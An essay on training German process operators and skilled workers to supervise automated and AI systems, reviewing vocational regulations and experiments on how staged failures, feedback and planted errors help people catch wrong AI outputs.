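Most of the firms that Böhle and Rose visited had a simpler way to keep operators familiar with the process, which was to rotate them between the control room and the plant. On any given shift an operator worked in only one of the two places. Some firms swapped the groups every week or two, others after six months or longer. Four people typically ran a small installation and eight a larger one, and the control-room operator talked by radio to colleagues who could walk to a pump and look at it.

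An operator who has just finished a two-week rotation outside knows which valves stick and which gauges are unreliable. She also knows the field crew, so she can judge what they mean when they radio in that something sounds odd. When she doubts a reading, she knows where to send someone to check it. Similar rotations would give people who supervise AI an independent check that a screen alone can't provide.

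The firms had not necessarily introduced rotation for these reasons. Some regulated it formally, while in others the operators partly arranged it among themselves because they disliked spending all their time in the control room. More than 90 percent of the control-room staff had also worked in the plant before, so most would have known the equipment even without rotating. Böhle and Rose did not compare plants with and without rotation, so its effect on safety or reliability is unknown.

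Rotation alone doesn't prevent skill decay, and this limit matters a great deal for AI supervision. Walking through a plant while the automatic controllers run it keeps up an operator's knowledge of the equipment but gives her little practice in controlling the process by hand.

Böhle and Rose also saw firms cutting staff in the plant to a minimum and leaving only residual tasks there, which meant fewer operators could rotate through outdoor posts. Böhle and Rose proposed that designers let operators choose the mix of automatic and personal control in each situation. This would also provide some of the hands-on practice that rotation lacks, though a firm that wants to produce every tonne at the lowest cost has a reason to refuse.

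### What the regulations left open

BASF's *Operateur* course is early evidence that the national curriculum did not fully prepare people for continuous plants. The 2009 regulation covers control much better, but it still emphasizes running a plant whose controls work. Apprentices learn to operate plants "with the help of" control components, and no objective requires them to keep a process steady after those components have failed. The regulation allots six weeks to starting up, running and shutting down a plant and refers to the plant's operating instructions, which are least useful in situations nobody foresaw.

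The examination also gives process control little weight. Candidates carry out a production process in a seven-hour practical test, which counts for 30 percent of the final result. The test must include a control task, which counts for 6 percent of the final result. A written paper on process control counts for another 5 percent. Candidates can do poorly on that paper and still qualify if they avoid the lowest possible mark and their other results, including economics and social studies, are good enough. Examiners may build a failure into the practical task, but the regulation doesn't require them to.

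Apprentices deal with faults throughout the curriculum. They must respond to deviations while distilling and filtering, start the prescribed measures in a disturbance, and find errors in control circuits. They must also pass a separate written paper in which they recognise and narrow down faults and propose remedies. Start-up and shutdown are also valuable practice, because they are among the times when a process is least stable and the operator has the most to do. Practising a full takeover would need a simulator or a small installation where mistakes do little harm.

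By 1979, BASF's training centre had a hall with glass columns where apprentices could watch reactions that steel would hide in a real plant. The apprentices ran processes there, and instructors then moved them step by step from the visible liquid to cutaway models, flow diagrams and symbols. An AI supervisor would need a similar sequence, learning the process first, then the instruments, and then the automatic system.

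Under the regulations, operators seem to have learned to recognise faults and take the first steps, but there was much less assurance that they could take over. The evidence is mainly the wording of the regulations, and a good employer could easily have taught more.

Employers decide how much automation training apprentices receive beyond the minimum. The regulation lets firms change the order and timing of training where their operations require it, and has the employer choose four optional ten-week modules from a list of 19. The list includes automation technology, but also logistics, laboratory technology and "international competence". Two apprentices with the same certificate may therefore differ by ten weeks in their training on the subject most relevant to supervising an automatic system. Employers have this choice because a paint factory and a refinery need different skills, though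 the compulsory 40 weeks and the common examination requirements apply to both. Firms often don't know which apprentices will work in a control room, which makes it hard to require the automation module only for them.

A vague training regulation could help a capable firm. Wegner expected that a new regulation would require no serious changes at BASF, because the company already taught more than the 1958 regulation required, including measuring and control technology, which that regulation barely mentioned. BASF also advised other firms and suggested that smaller ones train apprentices jointly.

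Training after the apprenticeship is even looser. In most of the cases Baethge-Kinsky studied, firms taught workers to use the new technology but rarely went further. Managers noticed the skills a new interface required but often missed changes in the work itself, such as the need to reason about a process from large amounts of data. Baethge-Kinsky doesn't conclude that firms need far more courses, since most of the old skills remained useful and the job changed only gradually. He recommends writing the new requirements into a binding curriculum and organising work so that people learn while doing it.

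## Networked production and AI in vocational curricula since 2018

On 1 August 2018, Germany changed the training regulations for eleven metal and electrical occupations, including machinists, mechatronics technicians and the electronics technicians who maintain automated plants. Every apprentice in these occupations had to learn about digital work and data security, while firms could choose whether to teach additional modules on subjects such as 3D printing. Because both changes reached the same firms on the same day, the revision is the closest thing Germany has to a trial of compulsory and optional content as ways of getting AI supervision into an apprenticeship.

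### The 2018 revision

The revision responded to networked production, which German industry calls Industry 4.0. Machines, workpieces and planning software exchange data and adjust to one another. A machine can report that a tool is nearly worn out, for example, and the software can order a new one. When such a system goes wrong, the fault may be mechanical, electrical or in the data. *The 4th industrial revolution* (2020), which draws on interviews and workshops with 124 people, argued that workers on these systems need mechanical, electronic and computing skills together. The researchers sought out companies already introducing networked production, so the findings describe early adopters better than the average factory.

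The engineering employers' associations and IG Metall worked unusually fast, partly because they amended the existing regulations instead of rewriting them. A joint team analysed the occupations, ran workshops with companies and scientists, and published recommendations in March 2017. The new rules took effect 17 months later. Hannover Messe reported that the employers' federation Gesamtmetall was pleased with this "agile process".

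The compulsory item has the same content in all eleven occupations. Apprentices learn to handle data securely, follow data protection rules, use assistance and diagnostic systems, and recognise and act on irregularities in IT systems. From 2021, written examinations were to include questions on the new content, according to IG Metall (2018).

The objective about irregularities comes closest to AI supervision but covers only some cases. An AI system that recommends the wrong valve setting may be working as designed, with no irregularity for a technician to find. The operator has to tell from the process that the recommendation is wrong. An instructor could stretch the objective to cover this, or could teach it as a lesson about suspicious emails.

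The seven optional modules count as additional qualifications. Metalworkers can choose process integration, system integration, IT-based changes to a plant, or additive manufacturing (3D printing). Electronics technicians can choose programming, IT security or digital networking, and mechatronics technicians can choose any of these three or additive manufacturing. Each module takes about eight weeks, as long as machinists had to spend on CNC programming after 1987. In the additive manufacturing module, apprentices design parts on a computer, choose a printing process, adapt the 3D data to it and plan the production run (IHK, *Additive Fertigungsverfahren*).

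Firms teach the modules without the vocational schools. The apprentice completes a practical task at work, writes a report on it, and then discusses the case for 20 minutes with examiners from the local chamber of industry and commerce. This format would suit AI supervision fairly well, because an apprentice could report on a fault she found in a real system and the examiners could ask how she recognized it. But it would not show whether she could find another under time pressure.

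### How many apprentices took the modules

DIHK, the chambers' national association, counted 26 module examinations in winter 2018 and 62 in summer 2019 (Schwarz, 2019, *Prüfen von Zusatzqualifikationen in der Ausbildung*). About 42,000 people start training in these occupations every year. A dissenting opinion in a 2021 parliamentary commission report compared 88 module candidates, evidently the sum of those two rounds, with about 41,000 examinees, or 0.2 percent, and called the modules a failure. In summer 2021 there were 134 module examinations.

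These counts make uptake look somewhat worse than it was. The winter round of 2018 came only months after the change. Summer rounds are unrepresentative too, because an apprenticeship of three and a half years normally ends in winter. Most summer candidates have shortened or extended their training or are repeating the examination. An apprentice who started in August 2018 would normally have taken the final examination in the winter of 2021/22, after all of these counts. Still, BIBB's evaluators Kaufmann, Winkler and Zinke (2022) also found in *Flexibilisierung in den industriellen Metall- und Elektroberufen* that apprentices very rarely took the examination. By contrast, 95 percent of new machinist apprentices had contracts under the compulsory CNC curriculum within two years of the 1987 reform.

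Most firms had never heard of additional qualifications before 2018, and the chambers had very little time to explain them. Experts who helped draft the rules had warned that eight extra weeks and an extra examination might put firms off. The examination was a minor obstacle. Kaufmann and colleagues found that examination work, extra costs and the chambers' support were of secondary importance to firms. A third of the chambers thought the examination's format good or very good, and half were neutral. Some examiners objected that nobody approves the practical task beforehand, so they discover from the finished report that a task was unsuitable.

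The modules need instructors who know the subject, and some firms had none. Firms therefore began with subjects their staff already understood, such as 3D printing. In the summer of 2019, most candidates took either additive manufacturing (typically industrial mechanics or toolmakers) or programming (typically electronics technicians). Most instructors would be unfamiliar with AI supervision, so firms would probably leave it until later.

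Small and medium-sized firms found the modules unattractive, hard to carry out and sometimes unnecessary. This is plausible for a workshop with a few unconnected machines, which can hardly keep an apprentice busy with system integration for eight weeks. But there is little direct evidence on small firms. BIBB held five regional workshops partly to reach them, but most participants worked for companies with more than 500 employees.

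Larger firms often taught the content without entering apprentices for the examination. They used the modules as a benchmark for their own training and built parts of them into the ordinary apprenticeship. One training manager said the regulations already allowed this. The number of examination candidates therefore understates how many apprentices learned the material, though those who didn't take the examination have no certificate for it.

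A gearbox manufacturer in the BIBB workshops put far more time into an extra qualification than the 2018 modules require. It wanted its industrial mechanics to install and commission electrical components at customers' sites, so it set up a first stage of more than 80 hours, which ends with a company certificate, and a second stage of 421 hours (more than ten working weeks) with a chamber examination. German safety rules reserve electrical work for people with the proper qualification, whereas no such rule applies to the 2018 modules. The comparison rests on a single firm, but it suggests that an optional module in AI supervision would attract few apprentices until a law, an insurer or an employer required it for some task.

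### Optional or compulsory

Employers and unions agreed on optional modules in 2018. IG Metall presented them as a response to job requirements that were changing differently from firm to firm, and pointed out that works councils could use the modules for existing staff as well as apprentices. The argument for keeping them optional is that if every firm had to teach subjects that half of them lacked the equipment for, some would stop training, as some small engineering firms did for a while after the 1987 reform.

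Critics of the modules worried that they would produce isolated solutions that smaller firms couldn't always carry out. They also pointed out that the modules left out the vocational schools and led to no further qualification. Some feared that firms would use the modules to solve their own problems, and that nobody would then press for the thorough revision the occupations needed. No thorough revision has followed, though slow negotiations could explain that just as well.

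Apprentice trainers tended to see the optional status as a disadvantage, and most of those BIBB asked thought the content should become compulsory. Kaufmann and colleagues concluded that the modules were only a transitional solution, but that a full revision was not needed in the short term because good firms were already adapting their training.

*Berufsprofile der M+E Industrie auf dem Prüfstand* (Gerdes and Kaufmann, 2025) sets out the competing models that employers and unions have since proposed for the next revision. The employers' association Gesamtmetall would merge the eleven occupations into three: industrial mechanic, industrial electronics technician and industrial mechatronics technician. Apprentices would share a core and then specialise, for instance in maintenance or production, by choosing from lists of qualifications. The employers expect leaner regulations that are easier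 to update, and they want vocational schools to concentrate on basic training.

IG Metall would keep more separate occupations and give them a larger common core. Fourteen occupations, including some two-year ones, would share core qualifications. These would take up 21 of the 42 months in a full apprenticeship and 12 months in a two-year one.

Unlike the 2018 modules, electives in the employers' model are part of the apprenticeship, and everyone has to choose some. That should prevent a repeat of the 0.2 percent uptake, but a firm would still choose the electives that suit its current machines. The employers' outline for industrial mechanics lists systematic fault-finding under maintenance, not production, where many of the people who watch automatic machines work. The lists are only illustrations, and the partners could easily move fault-finding to production.

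A core of 21 months would reach every apprentice, including those whose firms have no AI yet. This matters because an apprentice may work for forty years, mostly with machines that her training firm doesn't own. But many firms couldn't teach AI supervision themselves and would need help from schools or shared training centres. BIBB's evaluators want vocational schools to be able to teach elective modules. This would help small firms, but it conflicts with the employers' idea of confining schools to the basics.

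A reasonable division would be to teach the general skill of supervision in the core curriculum and the particular system in an elective. Every apprentice would learn to notice when an automatic system is wrong, check it against an independent source and carry on without it. Only apprentices whose firms use an AI controller would learn how that controller works. Neither side has proposed this for AI supervision specifically.

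BIBB planned a preliminary project that would produce benchmarks in 2027 for the revision. If the partners applied to the ministry in January 2028 and everyone kept to the agreed schedule, the first apprentices trained under the new rules would qualify in early 2033, almost fifteen years after the partial revision.

### AI in the curriculum

Regulations issued since August 2021 contain standard items shared by every occupation, including one on the digital workplace. It requires apprentices, among other things, to check and evaluate information they find in digital networks. According to IG Metall (2026), the new regulation for technical model makers includes this item, along with automation technology and systematic quality control.

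The standard item has to suit both a model maker and a hotel receptionist, so it can't specify what a wrong answer looks like in either job. The item covers roughly what EU law calls AI literacy. A model maker learns to catch a bad computer-generated design mainly from the parts of the curriculum about materials, moulds and measurement.

How much an AI supervisor needs to learn also depends on how much the system does on its own. *The role of artificial intelligence in skilled work* (Becker, 2022) uses an autonomy scale for industrial production that the German economics ministry published in 2019.

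| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing on its own | Has full control without assistance |
| 1 | Assists with selected functions | Makes all decisions |
| 2 | Runs on its own for a time in clearly defined areas | Sets the goals and remains responsible |
| 3 | Runs larger areas and warns of problems | Confirms proposed solutions or acts as the fallback |
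| 4 | Runs and adapts within set limits | Can monitor, or act in an emergency |
| 5 | Runs everything, even when conditions change | Can be absent |

Evonik's recommendations at Marl belong at level 1, because the operator decides whether to adopt each one. The controller at Yokkaichi is closest to level 4. Operators at level 1 practise their judgement whenever they accept or reject advice, which they no longer have to do at level 4. If a German plant switched from the first kind of system to the second, its operators would be supervising a system three levels higher with the same certificates. The need for deliberate practice should therefore rise as the system takes over, until it can run without anyone.

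Becker, citing Bainbridge, also argues that skilled workers must remain able to identify errors. The article proposes a way to describe jobs but doesn't test any training. Becker leaves open whether AI will create new skilled occupations, but notes that existing research tends to favour modernising the old ones. This is a good reason to teach chemical plant operators to supervise AI rather than train AI supervisors who know a little chemistry.

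Germany also has an additional qualification in AI and machine learning, and an advanced vocational qualification developed with it. As their names suggest, both are about the technology. Someone who knows how a model learns from examples can understand why a controller may fail in weather that was not in its training data. They also need to know what a distillation column should be doing in that weather, which a machine learning course won't teach them. Such a qualification is perhaps most useful to the technicians whom operators call at night to work out whether the model or the plant is at fault.

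An apprentice's certificate in machine learning is also weak evidence that she can supervise a system. To train a model, she has to measure its average accuracy on test data, but a supervisor sees one output at a time and rarely knows the right answer. An exam in AI supervision would have to give her a series of outputs, some wrong, and count both the errors she missed and the correct outputs she rejected. If examiners counted only missed errors, a candidate who rejected everything would pass.

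Switzerland is revising eight machine-industry occupations together in its Futuremem reform, including polymechanic and automation technician, whose curricula added CNC in 1998. Two industry associations, Swissmem and Swissmechanic, jointly sponsor the occupations, and in January 2026 they merged their basic vocational training work into Swissmem Berufsbildung. Revising the occupations together makes it easier to give polymechanics and automation technicians compatible training for machines they will both look after, but any technology the reform omits would be missing from all eight curricula.

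### Instructors and advanced qualifications

Germany is also rewriting the qualifications above the apprenticeship, and these changes may reach AI supervisors sooner than changes to the apprenticeship. Skilled metal and electrical workers can become master craftsmen, who lead teams and often train apprentices. Under the planned system, a worker would first qualify as a specialist in metal, electrical, mechatronic or process technology. The law requires at least 400 hours of learning for this level, 1,200 for the next, which includes the master craftsman, and 1,600 for the highest.

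The specialist in process technology would resemble the *Operateur* whom BASF trained from 1970 in about 450 hours. An experienced operator who studied one day a week could complete 400 hours in a year. A course of that length could teach skills the apprenticeship leaves out, such as running a plant by hand after its controls have failed. Whether the course includes them will depend on the regulation and on the company experts who draft it.

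The master's examination also certifies that the candidate is fit to train apprentices. Adding AI supervision to it would help with the shortage of instructors that held back the 2018 modules. An instructor who has never had to overrule an automatic system can explain the rules for doing so, but can't easily show an apprentice what a suspicious reading looks like. Germany could copy the instructor courses that accompany Swiss curriculum updates.

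The employers' and union organisations agreed on the outline of the new system in December 2024 and applied to the ministry in February 2025. BIBB has been drafting the regulation since the autumn of 2025. *Novellierung des M+E-Fortbildungssystems* (Kaufmann, Thimm and colleagues, 2025) describes the project. On IG Metall's timetable, BIBB's main committee decides in December 2026, and work on course plans and new examinations starts in March 2027. Someone who began the specialist's course in the spring of 2027 could finish in the spring of 2028, a little over three years after the agreement, which is less time than an apprenticeship takes.

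The partners started in 2023 and worked on a common position for more than a year before any of this happened. Even so, an advanced qualification can bring new content to experienced workers faster than an apprenticeship can bring it to newcomers.

### Training people already at work

Most workers never take an advanced qualification, and they learn about a new system from a short course or by trying it out. University graduates generally get more continuing training than people with an apprenticeship, so the gap between them tends to widen over a career. *Continuous vocational education and training and new technologies* (Stöckl and Struck, 2025) uses German surveys of companies and their employees to examine whether that also happens when the employer introduces new technology. It distinguishes simple from complex software and older from networked machines.

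They had expected graduates to attend more courses, especially on complex systems, but found only marginal differences between the two groups. Graduates did study more on their own, from books or learning programs or by experimenting with the system. A firm that buys a new machine apparently has reason to send its operators on a course, whatever their schooling.

This is encouraging for AI supervision, with two reservations. Attendance doesn't show what a course covered, and an afternoon with the supplier learning to use a screen would count. Self-study is also a poor way to learn about hidden errors, because someone experimenting with an AI tool finds out what it can do but may not notice when it is wrong. Workers with an apprenticeship do less self-study, so they depend more on what the course covers.

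The study mainly compares workers by education, not age, although the German record is more worrying for older workers. Economic theory predicts that firms will train them less, because there is less time for the training to pay off. An eight-week course costs about 15 percent of a year's wages. Ignoring interest, a worker with 30 years left must become 0.5 percent more productive to cover that cost, and a worker with five years left must become 3 percent more productive. For supervisors, this calculation leaves out the most important benefit, which is preventing accidents. An operator who prevents one serious accident in her last five years may repay the cost of training her whole shift, but an employer who looks only at daily output will miss that benefit.

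Baethge-Kinsky argues against a large retraining programme. Baethge-Kinsky's team interviewed 55 managers and specialists and 40 workers, and watched people at work. Only one of the ten firms studied had significantly changed how it organised production. Maintenance workers with a new digital assistant still did repairs. When the systems proved imperfect, managers often let the workers decide how to use them.

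Those findings mostly date from 2017, when automation in these firms followed complex rules that people had written. They also concern which tasks each job includes, and those can stay the same while workers perform some of them much less often. Baethge-Kinsky found signs of this. The digital systems tended to reduce opportunities to learn at work, though their promoters had promised the opposite. On some assembly lines a monitor displayed every step, and at one firm lights showed the worker which part to pick up.

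At one of the two chemical producers, the new software ran the sequences for starting up parts of the plant and for individual steps such as distillation. Operators were still responsible for start-ups but had fewer chances to carry them out by hand.

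## What experiments show about teaching people to catch AI errors

A training regulation could require apprentices to recognise when an automatic system is wrong, but that would do little good unless practice improves the skill. For about twenty years, psychologists have tested whether it does, first with simulated plants and more recently with doctors, programmers and students using current AI. Training often helped people catch the exact kind of failure they had practised on, but helped much less with other kinds.

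### Hits, misses and false alarms

When a supervisor checks an AI output, intervening on a wrong output is a hit, letting a wrong output pass is a miss, and intervening on a correct output is a false alarm. If an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, a supervisor who catches 80 percent of the wrong ones and rejects 5 percent of the rest will have 40 hits and about 498 false alarms.

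| | She intervenes | She lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50 wrong outputs | 40 hits | 10 misses |
| 9,950 correct outputs | about 498 false alarms | about 9,452 correct acceptances |

The supervisor intervenes about 538 times and is right in 40 cases, or about 7 percent. She may still be good at her job, because AI errors are so rare that even a low rate of false alarms produces far more false alarms than correct interventions. But a manager who looks only at her interventions may ask her to intervene less.

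Two quantities describe her performance. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain them for search tasks such as finding weapons in X-ray images of luggage. Sensitivity is how well she can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. Her threshold is how much evidence she wants before she intervenes. Sensitivity follows from the two rates:

sensitivity = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

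*z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 80 percent becomes 0.84 and 5 percent becomes −1.64. Her sensitivity is therefore about 2.5, compared with 0 for someone who guesses.

Suppose the manager's complaints make her more reluctant to intervene, and her false alarms fall to 1 percent while her ability to tell errors from correct outputs stays the same. Her hit rate then drops to 56 percent, and she misses 22 errors instead of 10. Her record may still look better, because she intervenes only about 128 times and is right in 22 percent of those cases. The change prevents about 400 false alarms but adds 12 misses, so it is worthwhile only if a miss does less than about 34 times as much harm as a false alarm. That could be true of spelling mistakes in a report, but it is unlikely to be true of a tumour on a scan, where a false alarm usually means that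 somebody looks again.

Training can improve people's ability to tell wrong AI advice from correct advice (their sensitivity), which helps at any threshold for overriding the AI. It can also move that threshold, which trades one kind of mistake for the other. Researchers can't distinguish these effects by counting only the errors people caught. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right three times out of four. Participants overrode 44 percent of the wrong advice and 32 percent of the correct advice with one version of the interface, compared with 35 percent and 23 percent with another. Sensitivity works out to roughly 0.3 and 0.4, respectively, not far above guessing. The interface changed how often people went along with the AI but hardly changed how well they judged its advice.

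Supervisors also learn more slowly on the job when errors are rare. A supervisor who handles 40 cases a day sees 200 a week, so if 1 output in 200 is wrong, she encounters about one error a week. If 1 in 5,000 is wrong, she encounters about one every 125 working days, or roughly half a year. If she misses that one, a year can pass before she knowingly sees the system fail.

Researchers can't wait for rare AI errors to occur naturally, so they make errors common, often a quarter or half of all cases. Most controlled studies of AI supervision also use artificial checking tasks, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out. The error rates in these experiments are therefore poor estimates of workplace error rates. The difference between people with and without a given kind of training is more informative.

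### Meeting failures in training

The obvious method is to let trainees see the machine fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) with 24 engineering students in Berlin, who supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. The system regulated itself until something broke. A software aid then raised an alarm, proposed a diagnosis and listed the repair steps. The students could check the aid against tank levels, gas flows and a graph of the past four minutes. They had to click to see each reading, which vanished after ten seconds, so the researchers could count exactly how much each student checked.

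On the first day the students practised finding faults by hand. On the second they trained with the aid for an hour, during which ten faults occurred. All of them were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, it raised no alarm for two of the ten faults. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes and faced 14 more faults. The aid raised no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

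At the tenth fault, 80 percent of the students who had only heard the warning noticed nothing until the system was in a critical state, compared with 18 percent of those who had met failures in training. By the thirteenth fault, the warned students had learned the same lesson from the test itself, and the figures were 22 and 18 percent. People seem to need to experience a missed alarm before they take the warning seriously, and training lets that happen where it does no harm.

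Practice with missed alarms did not help students catch the aid's false diagnosis. Seventy-four percent ordered the wrong repair, with almost the same proportion in each group. Most of those who made the mistake had not looked at all the readings they needed, but one in five had looked at them all and still followed the aid. More checking wouldn't have helped those students, who needed to understand what the readings implied.

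The same researchers had earlier run the reverse experiment, in which the aid gave some trainees false diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues report that those trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but were no more watchful when the aid was silent. People apparently learn to distrust one function of a machine while trusting the others, which is sensible if the others are reliable.

In a larger test, 45 people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process with an automatic repair facility that was either fully reliable, prone to missing faults or prone to misdiagnosing them. They returned a week later for a three-hour session. Those who had trained with missed faults were very likely to follow a wrong diagnosis, and misdiagnoses in general led to many more errors than missed faults did. The differences in trust that people brought from their training disappeared during the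 session.

These results qualify Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The Berlin students became much better at noticing faults the automation missed, but they remained just as likely to follow its wrong advice. Automation bias includes both errors. With about a dozen students in each group, the exact percentages mean little, but the gap at the tenth fault is too large to put down to chance.

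This suggests building a curriculum from a list of the ways a particular system can fail and staging each one in training. A plant that trains its operators only on missed alarms would leave them unprepared for confident wrong recommendations.

### Telling people whether they were right

Staged failures work only if trainees find out about them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this by varying whether participants found out that the AI had been wrong. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. The researchers chose hard questions, on which students in a pilot scored 47 percent, slightly below chance. Participants then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot that argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The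 first four conversations established the chatbot's track record, and the researchers used the fifth to measure how much participants relied on it.

When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the helpful chatbot 67 percent of the time and the unhelpful one 21 percent. Without that feedback, the chatbot that was always wrong persuaded them 48 percent of the time and the one that was always right 38 percent. They could not tell the two apart from their arguments. People also started with high trust and lowered it only when they saw evidence of mistakes. In another experiment, they trusted chatbots more often than human advisers, 83 percent of the time against 65. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey similarly found in *Misuse of automation* that failures change trust and checking more than reliable operation does.

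The students in these experiments knew too little to check the chatbot, and a qualified supervisor should know more. But many jobs, such as recruitment, resemble the version without feedback. In those jobs, training on past cases with known outcomes may be the only way for supervisors to learn how much to trust the system.

Feedback may also have helped programmers, who know their own subject. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people write Python with a coding agent in two rounds of three tasks. In each round the agent delivered one correct program, one with a defect that the automatic checks caught, and one with a defect that they missed. The instructions stated that passing the checks didn't guarantee a program was correct. In the first round participants fixed the hidden defect in 10 of 36 cases. After seeing how their programs had really performed,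 they fixed the hidden defect in 18 of 35 cases in the second round.

Some of that gain may be due to familiarity with the set-up, since everyone got the feedback and there was no comparison group. Participants' confidence barely changed. In 79 percent of the cases where they had missed the hidden defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was a better sign of whether they had found the defect. They took almost 11 minutes on the defects they found and less than 6 on those they missed. Instructors would do better to judge whether a trainee has really checked something by looking at what she did than by asking how sure she is.

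A visible failure made the programmers alert only briefly. When the task with the hidden defect came directly after one where the checks had failed, they fixed the defect in 12 of 24 cases. With one correct program in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The Berlin students, by contrast, were still alert at the thirteenth fault, after two that the aid had handled correctly. The numbers are small, but a plausible reason for the difference is that the students had discovered that the aid could fail silently, whereas the programmers may have learned from the failed checks to expect failures to be visible.

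Feedback can also make people miss more errors when errors are rare. Someone who looks for a rare target and gets feedback after every case will hear hundreds of times that "nothing there" was correct. She then demands more evidence before she reports a target, so she misses more of the few that appear. Caruso and colleagues describe this pattern in experiments on road hazards and cancerous blood cells, where feedback made both novices and experts more reluctant to report a target. Without feedback, the amount of evidence they required hardly changed.

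This is compatible with what Jones's students did. Their chatbot was often or always wrong, so they learned something new about its reliability from the feedback. When a system is right 199 times out of 200, people mainly learn from case-by-case feedback that it is right. They will judge its reliability accurately and still do worse at catching its errors, which is their job. A supervisor of a very reliable system therefore needs feedback on more failures than occur in her work.

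### Planted errors

Weapons in luggage are extremely rare, so for years many airports have used software that inserts stored images of guns, knives or bombs into the X-ray images of real bags. Many countries require it. Screeners learn immediately when they have spotted an inserted image. The same method would work for people who review AI recommendations, since someone could mix in a few wrong ones and withdraw them before they did any damage.

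In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among similar Ls. A T was present in 10 percent of 250 trials. In some sessions the researchers mixed in 50 more trials that all contained a T and told the students afterwards that it had been there. This raised the overall share of trials with a T to 25 percent. In those sessions the students found more of the Ts in the original 250 trials, and false alarms stayed around or below 2 percent.

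In a follow-up, people looked for both a T and an O while the researchers varied how often each appeared among the planted trials. As with the Berlin students, people improved at what they had practised, with the largest gains on whichever letter was planted more often. Eye tracking showed that they looked more readily at items resembling that letter, but didn't search more of the display. Feedback mattered less than the impression that targets were common.

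Planting errors can also change how readily people raise an alarm. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 290 people on a platform where users compete for prizes by labelling medical images. They had to decide whether white blood cells were cancerous, and 20 percent of the cells in the real work were. A third of the images came with feedback. When 20 percent of the feedback images showed cancerous cells, people missed 35 to 40 percent of the cancerous cells in the real work. When 50 percent did, people missed fewer but raised more false alarms. An employer who plants errors should therefore expect more interruptions from false alarms, and should decide beforehand whether that is acceptable.

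Two other results are less favourable. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, including working in pairs and forcing people to slow down. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people examine each case. That is a harder test than the letter experiment, which compared planted trials with no help. A hospital where two people already read every scan may gain little from planted cases, while a control room with one person on shift might gain a lot.

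Planted errors have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, note that the threat images projected into baggage X-rays sometimes contain visible artefacts or impossible scenes, which could make them less effective. The size of the errors also matters. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and had experts check the ratings. The experts caught 44 percent of the errors and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the correct ratings. They caught 55 percent of four-point errors but only 29 percent of two-point errors. Training that uses only large errors may therefore not teach people to find smaller ones.

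If an AI system errs once in 5,000 cases, one planted error per working day would give a supervisor about 125 planted errors to practise on for each real one. This takes little effort where she reviews recommendations one at a time, as at Marl. It is impossible where an AI controller moves the valves itself, because a planted error would disturb the real process. Sites like Yokkaichi would have to use a simulator.

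Adding more people is an alternative to planting, but the arithmetic can work against it. In a laboratory study that Epping and colleagues analysed, 10 percent of the cells were cancerous and individuals missed 51 percent of them. When the researchers took majority votes among seven people, the misses went up. With three people who each catch an error with probability *p*, the chance that a majority catches it is

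*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If three people judge independently and each has a 30 percent chance (*p* = 0.3) of catching an error, a majority vote catches about 22 percent of errors, which is worse than one person working alone. If a single objection were enough, they would catch about 66 percent, but individual false alarm rates of 5 percent would add up to about 14 percent for the group. A single objection is also enough under the AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches.

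Epping's team found a better use for a group. They asked people for the probability that a cell was cancerous instead of a yes or no, and used the images with known answers to correct the estimates with the formula

ln(*f* / (1 − *f*)) = *α* ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + *β*

where *p* is the estimate and *f* the corrected one. If *α* were 1 and *β* were 1.1, for instance, an estimate of 30 percent would become 56 percent and the cell would count as suspicious. After correcting individuals and then groups of nine, the researchers had a miss rate of about 9 percent, against 28 percent for groups of nine who answered yes or no. Nobody became better at looking at cells. The formula removed a bias that people shared, and it worked because the platform had enough images with known answers to measure that bias.

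### What a supervisor needs to know

People can prepare to supervise AI by learning about AI in general, the weaknesses of a particular system, or the work that system does. General AI training is the easiest for employers to buy and the closest of the three to what the EU's AI literacy duty requires.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial run in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70 percent of the physicians in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's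 *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Physicians who received sound AI recommendations on all six cases scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning. Those who received flawed recommendations on three of the six scored 73.3 percent, and the gap was 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the two groups did equally well on the other three cases, the flawed recommendations lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases where they appeared.

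In the trial, 20 hours of AI literacy training did not fully protect physicians from bad advice. The training may still have helped, because the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Among the programmers Dissanayake and colleagues studied, experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to how many hidden defects they fixed. Experience with AI tools is different from a course in AI, but neither result gives employers much reason to rely on general knowledge of AI to catch errors.

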